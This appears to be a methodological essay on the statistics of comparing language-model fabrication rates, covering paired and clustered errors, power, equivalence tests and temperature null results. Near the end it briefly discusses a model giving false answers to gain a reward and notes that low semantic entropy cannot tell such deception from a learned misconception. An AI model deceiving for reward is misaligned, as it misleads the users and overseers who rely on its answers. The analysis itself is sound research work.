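The rates are 30% and 25%. If each model had answered its own separate set of *n* = 400 questions, the standard error of the gap would be

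√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*],

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. That is about 3.2 points, which gives a margin of 6.2 points, so the 5-point gap could easily be chance.

But the models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is usually hard for the other. The gap comes entirely from the 60 questions on which only one of them fabricated. If *b* = 40 is the number on which only the small model did and *c* = 20 the number on which only the large one did, the paired standard error is

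√{[(*b* + *c*)/*n* − ((*b* − *c*)/*n*)²]/*n*}.

The standard error is about 1.9 points, which gives a margin of 3.8. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about 1.2 to 8.8 points, so the gap is now distinguishable from zero.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the paired calculation wherever it is practicable, since it costs nothing extra. How much it helps depends on how many fabrications the two models share:

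| Questions on which both fabricate | Paired margin |
|---|---|
| 30 (expected if the models' errors were unrelated) | 6.2 points |
| 80 | 3.8 points |
| 100 (the maximum) | 2.1 points |

Readers can't work out this overlap from the two fabrication rates alone, so testers should publish each model's result on every question. When they haven't, readers can use the standard error of a single model's score as a rough estimate of the paired standard error. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that the two are usually close. In the example, this gives a margin of about 4.4 points, close to the true 3.8. The rule is only a rough guide here because Wang measured correctness rather than fabrication and compared models whose scores were fairly close.

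Sometimes the gap is so small that the overlap between the two models' fabrications hardly matters. Claude 3 Haiku's fabrication rate on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions was only 0.3 points above Claude 3 Sonnet's, and the unpaired margin of error was about 1.7 points. The gap would be significant in a paired test only if there were no more than about 45 questions on which one model fabricated and the other didn't, which is very unlikely.

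### More samples or more questions

A model's chance of fabricating differs from one question to another, and its answers to a single question also vary. Call the first kind of variation the between-question variance, *B*, and the average of the second the within-question variance, *W*. With *n* questions and *K* samples of each, the standard error of one model's rate is

√[(*B* + *W*/*K*)/*n*].

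Extra samples shrink only *W*, whereas extra questions shrink everything. Suppose *B* is 0.15 and *W* is 0.06, which fits a model that fabricates 30% of the time:

| Questions | Samples of each | Total answers | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 2.3 points |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 2.0 points |
| 1,600 | 1 | 1,600 | 1.1 points |

Using four times as many questions halves the standard error. Taking ten samples of each question instead of one cuts it by about 14%, and even unlimited samples would cut it by less than 16%.

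Extra samples per question help more when the tester compares two models question by question. If the same questions are hard for both models, subtracting one model's result from the other's cancels most of the between-question variance. The within-question variance doesn't cancel, because the two models' answers are sampled independently. Suppose both models have the variances above and their fabrication probabilities correlate at 0.8 across questions. The between-question variance of the gap is then 0.15 + 0.15 − 2 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.06, and the within-question variance is 0.06 + 0.06 = 0.12. Taking ten samples per question instead of one reduces the total variance from 0.18 to 0.072 and the standard error by 37%.

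Wang found that in paired comparisons, variation among a model's answers to the same question typically adds more noise than variation between questions. On HumanEval, a programming test with 164 questions, an unpaired comparison with one answer per question can detect a difference of about 11 points between typical models. Either pairing or averaging over many samples lowers this to about 8 points, and doing both lowers it to 2–4.

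For a fixed number of answers, asking new questions is still always better than repeating old ones. But someone has to write and check each new question, while another sample only needs computing time. Repeated samples are also necessary for estimating how likely a model is to fabricate on a particular question.

Miller advises against trying to reduce noise by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the model give nearly the same answer every time. In Miller's example, a model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 1, the between-question variance is 1/12 and the within-question variance is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong, so the within-question variance disappears but the between-question variance rises to 1/4. The total is 1/4 in both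 cases, so a test with one answer per question is just as noisy as before, and extra samples per question can no longer reduce the noise. Wang found a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total noise was similar at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but more of it came from differences between questions at 0.2.

When answers are a single token, Miller suggests reading the probability of each answer directly from the model. This removes the within-question variance without repeated sampling.

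### How small a gap the test can detect

A test's statistical power is the chance that it will find a statistically significant gap when a real gap of a given size exists. Researchers usually aim for at least 80%. With a 5% limit on false positives, Miller's formula for the number of questions is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × *V*/*δ*²,

where *δ* is the true gap and *V* is the variance, across questions, of the difference between the two models' results. With repeated samples, *V* is the between-question variance of the gap plus each model's *W*/*K*.

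In the 400-question example, *V* is about 0.15 for the paired comparison and 0.40 for the unpaired one. If it stays at those values, the formula gives:

| True gap | Questions needed, paired | Questions needed, unpaired |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | about 120 | about 310 |
| 5 points | about 470 | about 1,260 |
| 2 points | about 2,900 | about 7,800 |
| 1 point | about 11,800 | about 31,400 |

The 400-question test was therefore slightly too small to detect a 5-point gap reliably. If the true gap is 5 points, a new test of the same size would miss it about a quarter of the time.

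Using slightly different assumptions, Miller calculates that finding a 3-point gap takes about 969 questions, and he suggests at least 1,000 for new tests. In another of his examples, with 198 questions, taking ten samples per question instead of one lowers the smallest gap the test can reliably detect from 13.2 to 7.5 points. The formula is most useful before the test, while the tester can still add questions or decide the comparison isn't worth running.

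### Questions that share a topic or document

All the formulas so far treat the questions as independent. Ten questions about the same document are not independent, because a model that misreads the document may fail several of them, so they provide less information than ten questions about ten documents.

Statisticians handle this with clustered standard errors. If *dᵢ* is the difference between the two models' results on question *i*, and *d̄* is the average difference, the tester first adds up *dᵢ* − *d̄* within each group of related questions, and then squares the totals:

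standard error = (1/*n*) √[Σ over groups (Σ within the group (*dᵢ* − *d̄*))²].

If the differences within a group tend to go in the same direction, they add up to a large total and the standard error rises. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the standard error stays close to the ordinary paired one.

Miller compared clustered and ordinary standard errors for single models' scores on real tests. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, it was almost twice as large. On RACE-H, which has only three or four questions per passage, it was 10% larger.

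For groups of equal size *m*, the standard error grows by a factor of about √[1 + (*m* − 1)*r*], where *r* is the correlation between results in the same group. If the 400 questions came from 40 documents with ten questions each, and *r* were 0.2, the paired margin would rise from 3.8 to 6.3 points, and the 5-point gap would no longer be distinguishable from zero. In a paired comparison, *r* is the correlation of the differences, so it isn't raised by documents that are equally hard for both models, but by documents or topics that favour one of them, such as a subject that only the large model has learned.

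In HalluHard, each model's medical claims come from 100 conversations, with up to 15 claims from each. If claims in the same conversation have a correlation of just 0.1, the margin of error is about 2.6 points, and the 2.5-point gap between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5 could be chance. Treating the claims as independent gives a margin of about 1.7 points, which makes the gap look significant.

Repeated answers to one question also form a group. In the example with 400 questions and ten samples of each, treating the 4,000 answers as independent would give a standard error of 0.7 points instead of 2.0. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing test results, uses clustered standard errors to avoid this mistake. Paraphrases of a question should be grouped too. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) estimates its uncertainty by repeatedly drawing random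 sets of questions, keeping all the paraphrases of each question together.

### Errors that more questions do not reduce

Adding questions to a test that uses one prompt wording makes the result more precise for that wording only. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, argues that ordinary margins of error therefore become more misleading as tests grow, because they shrink towards zero while the error from the choice of prompt and grader stays the same. In his safety and ideology examples, the ordinary standard errors were 53–70% smaller than those that accounted for these choices.

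A comparison of two models is less exposed than a single score, because a wording that raises both rates equally leaves the gap unchanged. The danger is a wording that affects the sizes differently, for example because the larger model follows an instruction to abstain more closely. Suppose the choice of wording shifts the gap between the two models with a standard deviation of 2 points:

| Design | 95% margin |
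|---|---|
| 400 questions, one wording | 5.4 points |
| 4,000 questions, one wording | 4.1 points |
| 400 questions, 80 in each of five wordings | 4.2 points |

Dividing the questions among five wordings helps almost as much as writing 3,600 new ones, and it doesn't require a single extra answer.

The largest source of variance in a score depends on the test. Messing had three language models grade the safety of responses to 36 prompts, and differences between these graders accounted for 44% of the variance in the average score. Prompt wording by itself accounted for less than 0.5%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no grader, about 80% of the variance came from the questions and under 3% from prompt wording. Messing recommends running a small pilot that varies everything at once to find the largest source of variance, then spending the rest of the budget on reducing it.

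The same model can give different results even at temperature zero, as Roig found on different servers. Messing cites experiments in which accuracy at that setting had a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points. In *DECLINECRAFT*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) measured how often models admit that they lack the answer to a question. They ran eleven models twice at temperature zero with the same retrieval settings. The rate typically changed by about 2 points between runs, and for Qwen3.5 122B-A10B it fell from 41.7% to 36.0%. If a tester runs the small model in one session and the large one in another, changes like these become part of the measured gap.

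### The number of models

Testing more models creates more chances for a false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired and clustered calculations to any number of models and applies them to six models on 1,497 questions. Six models make 15 pairs. If the models were all equally good and the 15 comparisons were independent, at least one would look significant at the 5% level about 54% of the time. A tester can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each pair. For a question about size, it is often simpler to choose one comparison in advance, such as the smallest model in a family against the largest.

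A study that looks for a trend across models has the opposite problem, because each model counts as one observation however many questions it answers. In their study of abstention, for example, Thakur and colleagues wrote 300 questions about features added to the video game *Minecraft* after March 2025, and gave the models passages from an older copy of the game's wiki. The right response was to admit that the information was missing. When asked how much protection copper horse armor gives, Qwen3 32B wrongly answered that no such item exists. Both that answer and an invented number counted as failures.

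Across the 20 models with published weights, Thakur and colleagues calculated rank correlations with size. These run from −1 to +1 and measure how consistently one quantity rises or falls with another. The table adds a figure for accuracy and active parameters, calculated from their results for each model:

| | Total parameters | Active parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Correct abstention | −0.24 (*p* = 0.31) | +0.21 (*p* = 0.37) |
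| Accuracy on answerable questions | +0.60 (*p* = 0.005) | about −0.1 |

Neither correlation for abstention is statistically significant, but 20 models are too few to show that abstention is unrelated to size. The approximate 95% interval runs from −0.62 to +0.23 for total parameters and from −0.26 to +0.60 for active ones, so the results are compatible with larger models being considerably worse or considerably better at abstaining. To show that the relationship is negligible, a study would need an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out every effect large enough to matter.

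The comparison needs more models. More questions would hardly help, because each model's abstention rate already has a margin of error of only about 5 or 6 points, while the rates range from 13% to 74%. Twenty independent models give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.6. For the same chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, the comparison would need about 85 models.

Concluding that size improves accuracy but not abstention requires a test of the difference between the two correlations in the first column. It isn't enough that one is significant and the other isn't. With 20 models, a correlation becomes significant at about 0.44, so a correlation of 0.45 would be significant and one of 0.43 would not, though they are almost identical. The test also has to account for both correlations coming from the same models, whose accuracy and abstention are themselves correlated (at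 about −0.45).

For total parameters, a direct test on the published results gives a *p*-value of about 0.03, which is some evidence that accuracy correlates more strongly with size than abstention does. For active parameters, abstention has the higher correlation, and the *p*-value is about 0.4. The conclusion therefore depends on whether size is measured in total or active parameters. Comparing abstention's +0.21 with accuracy's +0.60 would be a mistake, because the first is a correlation with active parameters and the second with total parameters.

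Even the *p*-value of 0.03 is probably too low, because its calculation assumes the models are independent and half of them are versions of Qwen. The four models with the lowest abstention rates are all from the Qwen3.5 and Qwen3-Next releases, which often answered that the new items did not exist. Without these four, the correlation between total parameters and abstention weakens from −0.24 to about −0.07, while the correlation between total parameters and accuracy stays above 0.6. Most of the apparent decline in abstention with size may therefore come from how one developer trained two recent releases.

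Comparisons within a model family avoid some of this difficulty, but here the results differ between families. In Gemma 3, correct abstention rose from 56.7% at 4 billion parameters to 71.3% at 27 billion, a gap well beyond the margin of error. In Qwen3 with reasoning switched on, it went from 62.9% at 4 billion to 58.0% at 235 billion, a difference smaller than the unpaired margin of about 8 points. Both margins may be too narrow, since up to ten questions came from the same wiki page.

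## What it shows when changing the sampling strategy changes nothing

Suppose a tester runs a model with greedy decoding and again at temperature 1, and the fabrication rate hardly changes. The rate may reflect a lasting property of the model, but a test that is too small or badly set up would also find no difference. Before drawing a conclusion about the model, the tester has to check whether the test could have detected a difference.

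Suppose the model fabricates on 30% of questions with greedy decoding and 31% at temperature 1, and the standard error of the difference is 2 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.9 to 4.9 points. Temperature 1 could therefore be raising the fabrication rate by almost 5 points, which is as large as some reported gaps between model sizes.

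To show that two rates are practically equal, the tester needs an equivalence test. The tester chooses a margin, the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and calculates a 90% confidence interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors to either side of the observed difference. The rates count as equivalent only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. If the true difference is as large as the margin, the tester has at most a 5% chance of wrongly declaring the rates equivalent.

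| Observed difference | Standard error | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 2 points | −2.3 to 4.3 | No | No |
| 1 point | 1 point | −0.6 to 2.6 | No | Yes |
| 2 points | 0.5 points | 1.2 to 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 points | 2 points | 1.7 to 8.3 | Yes | No |

With a standard error of 2 points, no result could have established equivalence within 3 points, because the interval is 6.6 points wide and the range from −3 to +3 is only 6. If the true difference is zero, having an 80% chance of establishing equivalence requires a standard error of about 1 point, which takes nearly four times as many questions.

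The tester should choose the margin before seeing the results, based on how the result will be used. Suppose a large model fabricates 5 percentage points less often than a small one, and an equivalence test shows that changing the sampler moves each model's rate by less than 3 points. The two rates could still move toward each other enough to close the gap. A margin of 1 point for each model would keep the change in the gap below 2 points.

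A null result can also mean that the new setting never took effect, for example because the software ignored it. The simplest check is to ask the same questions several times at each temperature and see whether the answers vary more at the higher one.

### No effect of size or temperature in Rust code

Zheng and colleagues studied how often models invent Rust packages, called crates, and found no effect of model size or temperature. They gave models 2,794 programming tasks: 1,001 questions from the forum Stack Overflow, 793 tasks based on functions in real projects, and 1,000 that a language model wrote from descriptions of existing crates. A program extracted the crate names from the generated code and flagged any that were not in a list of real crates. In the main comparison of six models, it flagged 22% of 48,494 crate references.

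To test size, they compared six versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder:

| Parameters | Flagged references |
|---|---|
| 0.5B | 20.4% |
| 1.5B | 21.6% |
| 3B | 18.8% |
| 7B | 20.8% |
| 14B | 21.4% |
| 32B | 20.1% |

A straight-line fit found no significant effect of parameter count (*p* = 0.912). The published rates can be used to estimate roughly how large an effect the data could have missed. With size on a logarithmic scale, the estimated change in the fabrication rate is almost exactly zero for each tenfold increase in parameters, with a 95% margin of about 2.2 percentage points. Over the whole range, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the data are consistent with a change of up to about 4 points in either direction, which is a fairly narrow range for a rate of 20%.

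This pattern does not extend to every family in the study. In DeepSeek-Coder-V2, the program flagged 18.46% of references from the 16-billion-parameter model and 21.92% from the 236-billion-parameter one. The 3.5-point gap is probably too large to be chance if each model produced about 8,000 references, the average in the main comparison, though references from the same task are not independent. Zheng and colleagues ran their significance test only on Qwen2.5-Coder because it was the only family with more than two sizes.

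A bigger problem is that about 45% of the flagged names were real Rust modules, such as `thread`, that the program mistook for separate crates. Some other names look like extraction errors. Five of the ten most frequent are standard Rust types with a "t" in front, such as "trefcell" for RefCell and "thashset" for HashSet, perhaps because the program read the code for a tab, "\t", as a letter. Another flagged name, "myenum", is more likely a type defined in the generated code than an invented crate.

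Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that false positives are possible and note that they applied the same rule to every model. But false positives can still hide a change that matters. Suppose they account for 12 percentage points of the 20% measured rate at every size. If truly invented crates fell by a quarter, from 8% of references to 6%, the measured rate would fall only from 20% to 18%, which the test could easily miss. Djire and colleagues, who asked models for package names directly, found a large difference in Rust between two sizes of Qwen 2.5.

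Zheng and colleagues compared four models at temperatures of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and again found no significant effect (*p* = 0.486). Their analysis allowed each model its own average fabrication rate but assumed that temperature affects every model in the same way. They had only one rate for each model at each temperature, so they had to treat any departure from that assumption as noise. If a higher temperature raised fabrication in two models and lowered it equally in the other two, the analysis would show no effect of temperature.

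It is also unclear how much the temperature setting changed the output. The fabrication rate of the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder stayed between 20.65% and 21.10% even as the temperature rose to 5. At that temperature, a token that was 22,000 times as probable as another becomes only about seven times as probable, so the model should have picked enough unlikely tokens to turn the code into nonsense. The software may have applied a cut-off before the temperature. If nucleus sampling with *p* = 0.9 comes first, a token with a probability of at least 90% is the only one left, and temperature can't affect the choice.

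One result suggests the measured rate could change. When the prompt told models to check their crate names and try again if they found a mistake, the rate fell by 2–3 points in all three models tested. But the prompt also told them to write out the full path to anything in Rust's standard library, so the rate may have fallen because fewer modules were mistaken for crates, rather than because the models invented fewer crates.

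### False details planted in medical cases

A null result for temperature is more convincing if the same test detects the effect of something else. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable to adversarial hallucination attacks* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) tested models on short medical cases that each contained a made-up detail, and counted a response as a hallucination if the model elaborated on that detail. According to a summary by the vendor Respan, the study ran six models on 300 cases under three conditions (default settings, a cautionary prompt and temperature zero), for a total of 5,400 responses.

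Omar and colleagues found no significant improvement from setting the temperature to zero. Their test could detect a large change, since the cautionary prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and GPT-4o's from 53% to 23%. Temperature zero did not produce a change that large, but the test might have missed a small one. If the 1,800 responses in each condition were independent, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4.4 points.

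The two changes probably differ in effect because the cautionary prompt changes the probabilities of the possible continuations, while temperature zero only makes the model choose the most probable one. When a prompt presents a false detail as fact, the most probable continuation may well accept it.

The prompt also supplied the false detail, which is unusual for fabrication. The null result is therefore weak evidence about how temperature affects details that a model invents on its own.

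### How an average can hide a change

A large, well-run test can produce equal averages even when the sampler has changed the result on every question. Suppose each question has two possible answers, one right and one wrong. The model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 on half the questions and the wrong answer a probability of 0.6 on the other half.

| Decoding | Fabrication where the right answer leads | Fabrication where the wrong answer leads | Average |
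|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 31% | 69% | 50% |
| Temperature 1 | 40% | 60% | 50% |

Between greedy decoding and temperature 1, the fabrication rate rises by 40 points on half the questions and falls by 40 points on the other half, so the average stays at exactly 50%. Adding more questions in the same proportions would only give a more precise estimate of zero average change.

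The result depends on that even split. If the right answer led on 70% of the questions, the average would be 30% with greedy decoding and 46% at temperature 1. A null result from one set of questions may therefore not hold for an easier or harder set, or for a larger model, since the right answer will probably lead on more questions when the model is larger.

To find hidden changes, the tester has to estimate the fabrication rate on each question under each setting, then average the sizes of the changes, ignoring their direction. Some apparent change is due to chance. If a model fabricates on a question 40% of the time and the tester draws two batches of 20 answers at the same temperature, the two measured rates will differ by about 12 points on average. The tester should therefore compare the change between settings with the change between two batches at one setting. In this example, a change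 of 40 points would be much larger than chance usually produces.

### Many settings, one set of probabilities

Getting the same result with several temperatures, top-k and nucleus sampling is weaker evidence than getting it from separate confirmations, because all of these methods start from the same next-token probabilities. None of them gives the model new information or changes the question.

Suppose a model gives one wrong name a probability of 90%, the right name 6% and another wrong name 4%. It fabricates 94% of the time at temperature 1, more than 99% at temperature 0.5, about 94% with top-k at *k* = 2, and always with greedy decoding or nucleus sampling at *p* = 0.9. All five rates are high because one wrong name has most of the probability. The five tests also share the same question, wording and grader, so a mistake in any of these would affect every result.

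When HalluHard varied the temperature, the average hallucination rates of two flagship models hardly changed. When TruthfulQA was run at a higher temperature, larger models still did worse. These checks make it less likely that either result depended on one temperature setting, but neither is an independent test of the models.

Other interventions change more than the sampler. The decoding method in Chakrabarti's study used a stronger model's probabilities, so it could supply knowledge that the tested model lacked. A new prompt changes the model's input, and therefore its probabilities. If fabrication stays the same under these changes too, that is better evidence of a persistent tendency than getting the same result at two temperatures.

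In voting, the tester draws several answers and keeps the most common one. This uses more information about the model's probabilities than a single draw but adds no outside facts. In the example with two possible answers, a vote among 11 samples picks the leading answer about 75% of the time. That lowers fabrication to 25% where the right answer leads and raises it to 75% where the wrong one does, so the average is still 50%.

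### Stable and arbitrary errors

How much the sampler can change an answer depends on whether the model's probability is concentrated on one meaning or spread over many. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a way to measure this. They draw ten answers to a question and group together those with the same meaning, which they define as each answer implying the other. Semantic entropy is then

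*H* = −Σ *P*(*c*) log *P*(*c*),

where *P*(*c*) is the estimated probability of meaning *c* and the sum runs over all the groups. If all ten answers give the same wrong year for the opening of a bridge, the entropy is zero. If they are split evenly among five wrong years, it is about 1.6, using natural logarithms. The fabrication rate is 100% in both cases.

Farquhar and colleagues use "confabulation" for a claim that is both wrong and arbitrary, meaning it depends on something irrelevant, such as the random seed. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes gave the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, G12D. They distinguish confabulations from consistent errors learned from bad data, "lies" in pursuit of a reward, and systematic failures of reasoning.

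Semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.79 across 30 combinations of model and task. This means that a randomly chosen wrong answer had higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 for models with 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Arbitrary errors seem to be common, but semantic entropy can't detect a false belief that a model repeats every time. It can also be misleadingly high when answers are grouped by meaning too strictly. In one example, the grouping treated "1998" and "1 October 1998" as different answers to a question about when a television service began.

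#### Errors that survive resampling

Some fabrications are very stable. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, selected 1,000 wrong answers that post-trained versions of Mistral 7B and Qwen3 8B had given with high confidence. They defined this as a geometric mean token probability of at least 0.95. They then drew ten new answers to each question at several temperatures:

| Temperature | Mistral 7B, same false answer | Qwen3 8B, same false answer | Mistral 7B, correct | Qwen3 8B, correct |
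|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 94.2% | 96.1% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 0.5 | 82.6% | 86.8% | 3.8% | 2.6% |
| 0.7 | 68.4% | 72.3% | 7.1% | 5.9% |
| 1 | 44.1% | 49.5% | 12.4% | 10.8% |

At temperature 1, the original false answer came back only about half the time, but the correct answer was still rare. If the remaining answers were also false, the fabrication rate fell only from 100% to about 88%, and a tester who recorded only that rate would miss most of the change in the answers.

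The general finding that many confident errors persist under moderate changes in temperature is more dependable than the exact percentages. Huang and colleagues describe the repetition figures in one place as a share of errors and in another as a share of samples, and neither reading fits easily with the rest of the paper. A four-token answer with a geometric mean probability of 0.95 has an overall probability of about 81%, so sampling at temperature 1 should repeat it at least that often, not 44–50% of the time. Counting only the errors that all ten samples repeated would give lower figures, but the paper reports more variety among the samples than that reading allows.

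These errors were also a minority, roughly 9–14% of all wrong answers, depending on the model and on which of the paper's tables one uses. The rest had lower probabilities, so changing the temperature could affect them more.

Post-training seems to make stable errors more common. Mistral 7B made 97 confident errors on 22,267 questions before post-training and 1,366 after. In Qwen3 8B, the number rose from 50 to 1,768, though another table in the paper lists 924 instead of 1,768. A finding that temperature has no effect on a post-trained model may therefore not apply to the same model before post-training.

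Confident errors are hard to spot by resampling. Huang and colleagues tried to separate 500 of them from 500 equally confident correct answers by checking how often ten samples agreed. They did little better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral 7B and 0.52 for Qwen3 8B. Farquhar and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.79, also in post-trained models, but the results are compatible because their test included answers of every level of confidence. Selecting only confident answers removes most of the variation that makes resampling useful.

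Changing the prompt did not help much here either. In a separate test of ways to reduce confident errors, a prompt that told the model to say "I do not know" when uncertain removed 5.6% of the errors but also lost about 35% of the correct answers. Voting over ten samples removed 6.8% of the errors and lost only 2.6% of the correct answers. A cautionary prompt that works well against a false detail planted in the question can therefore still work poorly against an error that the model produces with high probability by itself.

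#### Right and wrong answers to the same prompt

*A Geometric Analysis of Small-sized Language Model Hallucinations* examined the opposite case, in which one prompt produces both correct and fabricated answers. It used ten models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and no post-training. The 200 prompts asked about 100 recurring events in 2020 and 2022, such as who won a tennis tournament or a literary prize. Each model answered each prompt 150 times at temperature 1, with top-k at 50 and nucleus sampling at 0.9. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the answers.

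The analysis excluded the 22% of prompts that had fewer than five correct answers or fewer than five fabricated ones. On the remaining prompts, about 81% of answers were fabricated on average. The paper concludes that the models had the necessary knowledge and fabricated mainly because they failed to retrieve it.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. Five correct answers out of 150 is about 3%, which a model could reach by guessing. One prompt asked which country won rugby's Six Nations Championship, and a random guess among the six teams would be right about 25 times in 150. Labelling errors could also bring a prompt up to five correct answers. Claude's labels matched human judgements on 88% of a sample. If Claude marked just 5% of wrong answers as correct, a prompt with no correct answers would appear to have seven or eight.

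The prompts also told models to answer at length and add details, and Claude labelled a response as fabricated if it contained any false claim, so a response that named the right winner but the wrong score could count as fabricated. The study is good evidence that the same prompt can produce both fabricated and non-fabricated answers, but weaker evidence that the models had learned all these facts.

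The two studies' findings are compatible because the studies selected different errors. Huang and colleagues kept answers that post-trained models assigned high probability, while the geometric study kept prompts that drew varied answers from models without post-training. Neither study shows what share of a model's fabrications is stable. A tester could measure this by sampling several answers to each question in a representative set and reporting separately how often the model repeats one false claim and how often it produces different ones.

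### From a null result to a disposition

If a test is large enough to rule out all but a small difference in fabrication rate, and the settings clearly changed the model's output, a null result means that the choice among the settings tested has little effect on the average fabrication rate. If two studies of the same model report very different rates at temperatures within the tested range, the difference probably comes from something else, such as the questions or the grader.

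Finding that the sampling strategy makes no difference does not show whether the model has learned the correct answer. The model may repeat a false answer because it hasn't learned the correct one, or because it gives a common misconception a higher probability. Huang and colleagues measured where the first token of the correct answer ranked when a model made a confident error. On TriviaQA, a set of general trivia questions, the median rank was 6 for Mistral 7B and 5 for Qwen3 8B. On PopQA, which has more obscure facts, the median ranks were 42 and 16.

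When the model was wrong, the correct answer often ranked just below the wrong one for common facts but far down the list for obscure ones, though both kinds of error came from the same highly confident group. A high rank doesn't prove the model knew the answer, because many of the tokens near the top were fragments that could begin many different words. Rephrasing the question or giving the model a hint would better test whether it can produce the answer.

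A null result for the sampler also doesn't show how the model behaves under other prompts. Philosophers who write about dispositions give the example of a glass wrapped in packing material, which would survive a fall but is still fragile. Similarly, a cautionary prompt can prevent a model from fabricating at every temperature, but the model may still fabricate often without that prompt. GPT-4o's rate in the medical study was 23% with the cautionary prompt and 53% without it. A tester who used only the cautionary prompt could try many temperatures without discovering the higher rate.

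A fabrication rate that is stable at five temperatures and one that is stable under five different prompts support different claims about a model's disposition, and neither result covers combinations of temperature and prompt that the tester didn't try. The tester needs evidence from the other conditions before claiming that a model has a hidden tendency to fabricate.

A stable answer also doesn't show whether a model intended to deceive. A model that had learned a popular misconception and a model that gave a false answer to gain a reward could both repeat the same claim at every temperature, so low semantic entropy would not distinguish them. Variation doesn't rule out deception, since a model could deceive by giving different false answers. A researcher investigating deception would need other evidence, such as whether the model gives the correct answer when it has no incentive to give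 a false one.

### Whether the sampler affects model sizes differently

Finding no significant effect of the sampler in a small model, and none in a large one, doesn't show that the gap between them is stable. Suppose the rates are:

| | Greedy | Temperature 1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 40% | 43% | +3 points |
| Large model | 32% | 29% | −3 points |
| Gap | 8 points | 14 points | +6 points |

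If the standard error of each model's change is 2 points, neither change is significant, but the gap between the models has grown by 6 points. If the errors in the two changes are independent, the standard error of that growth is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. Its 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 11.5 points, so the growth is significant.

Statisticians call this an interaction between size and setting. To test for it, the tester runs every model under every setting on the same questions. For each question, the tester subtracts the large model's change between settings from the small model's, then averages these differences across questions. The standard error is calculated from how much the differences vary between questions, with related questions grouped together.

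An interaction is harder to detect than a change in one model. If both models' results are equally noisy and their errors are independent, the interaction's standard error is about 1.4 times as large, so the test needs twice as many questions for the same precision. To claim that the sampler affects both sizes equally, the tester also needs an equivalence test on the interaction. In the example, a measured interaction of zero would still have a 90% interval of about ±4.7 points, which is too wide to rule out a change that could erase a small gap.

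The effect of sampling strategy may depend on model size. When two sizes of Qwen 2.5 were sampled, one invented Python packages much more often than the other, but the gap disappeared with greedy decoding. Stable errors may also become more or less common with size. In the main results from Huang and colleagues, confident errors made up about 13% of Qwen3 8B's wrong answers and 16% of Qwen3 14B's. If larger models generally have a higher share of confident errors, changing the temperature would tend to change a smaller share of their wrong answers. However, two models are too few to establish a trend, and a model can switch from one false answer to another without changing its fabrication rate.

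None of the null results for temperature described here settles whether the sampler changes the gap between model sizes. Zheng and colleagues tested size and temperature separately, and their analysis of temperature assumed that it affects every model equally. HalluHard's check covered only two flagship models from different developers. Omar and colleagues compared different products, not a series of sizes. A direct test would compare the gap at different sampler settings within several model families, with and without a prompt that invites abstention, since the prompt may affect the result.
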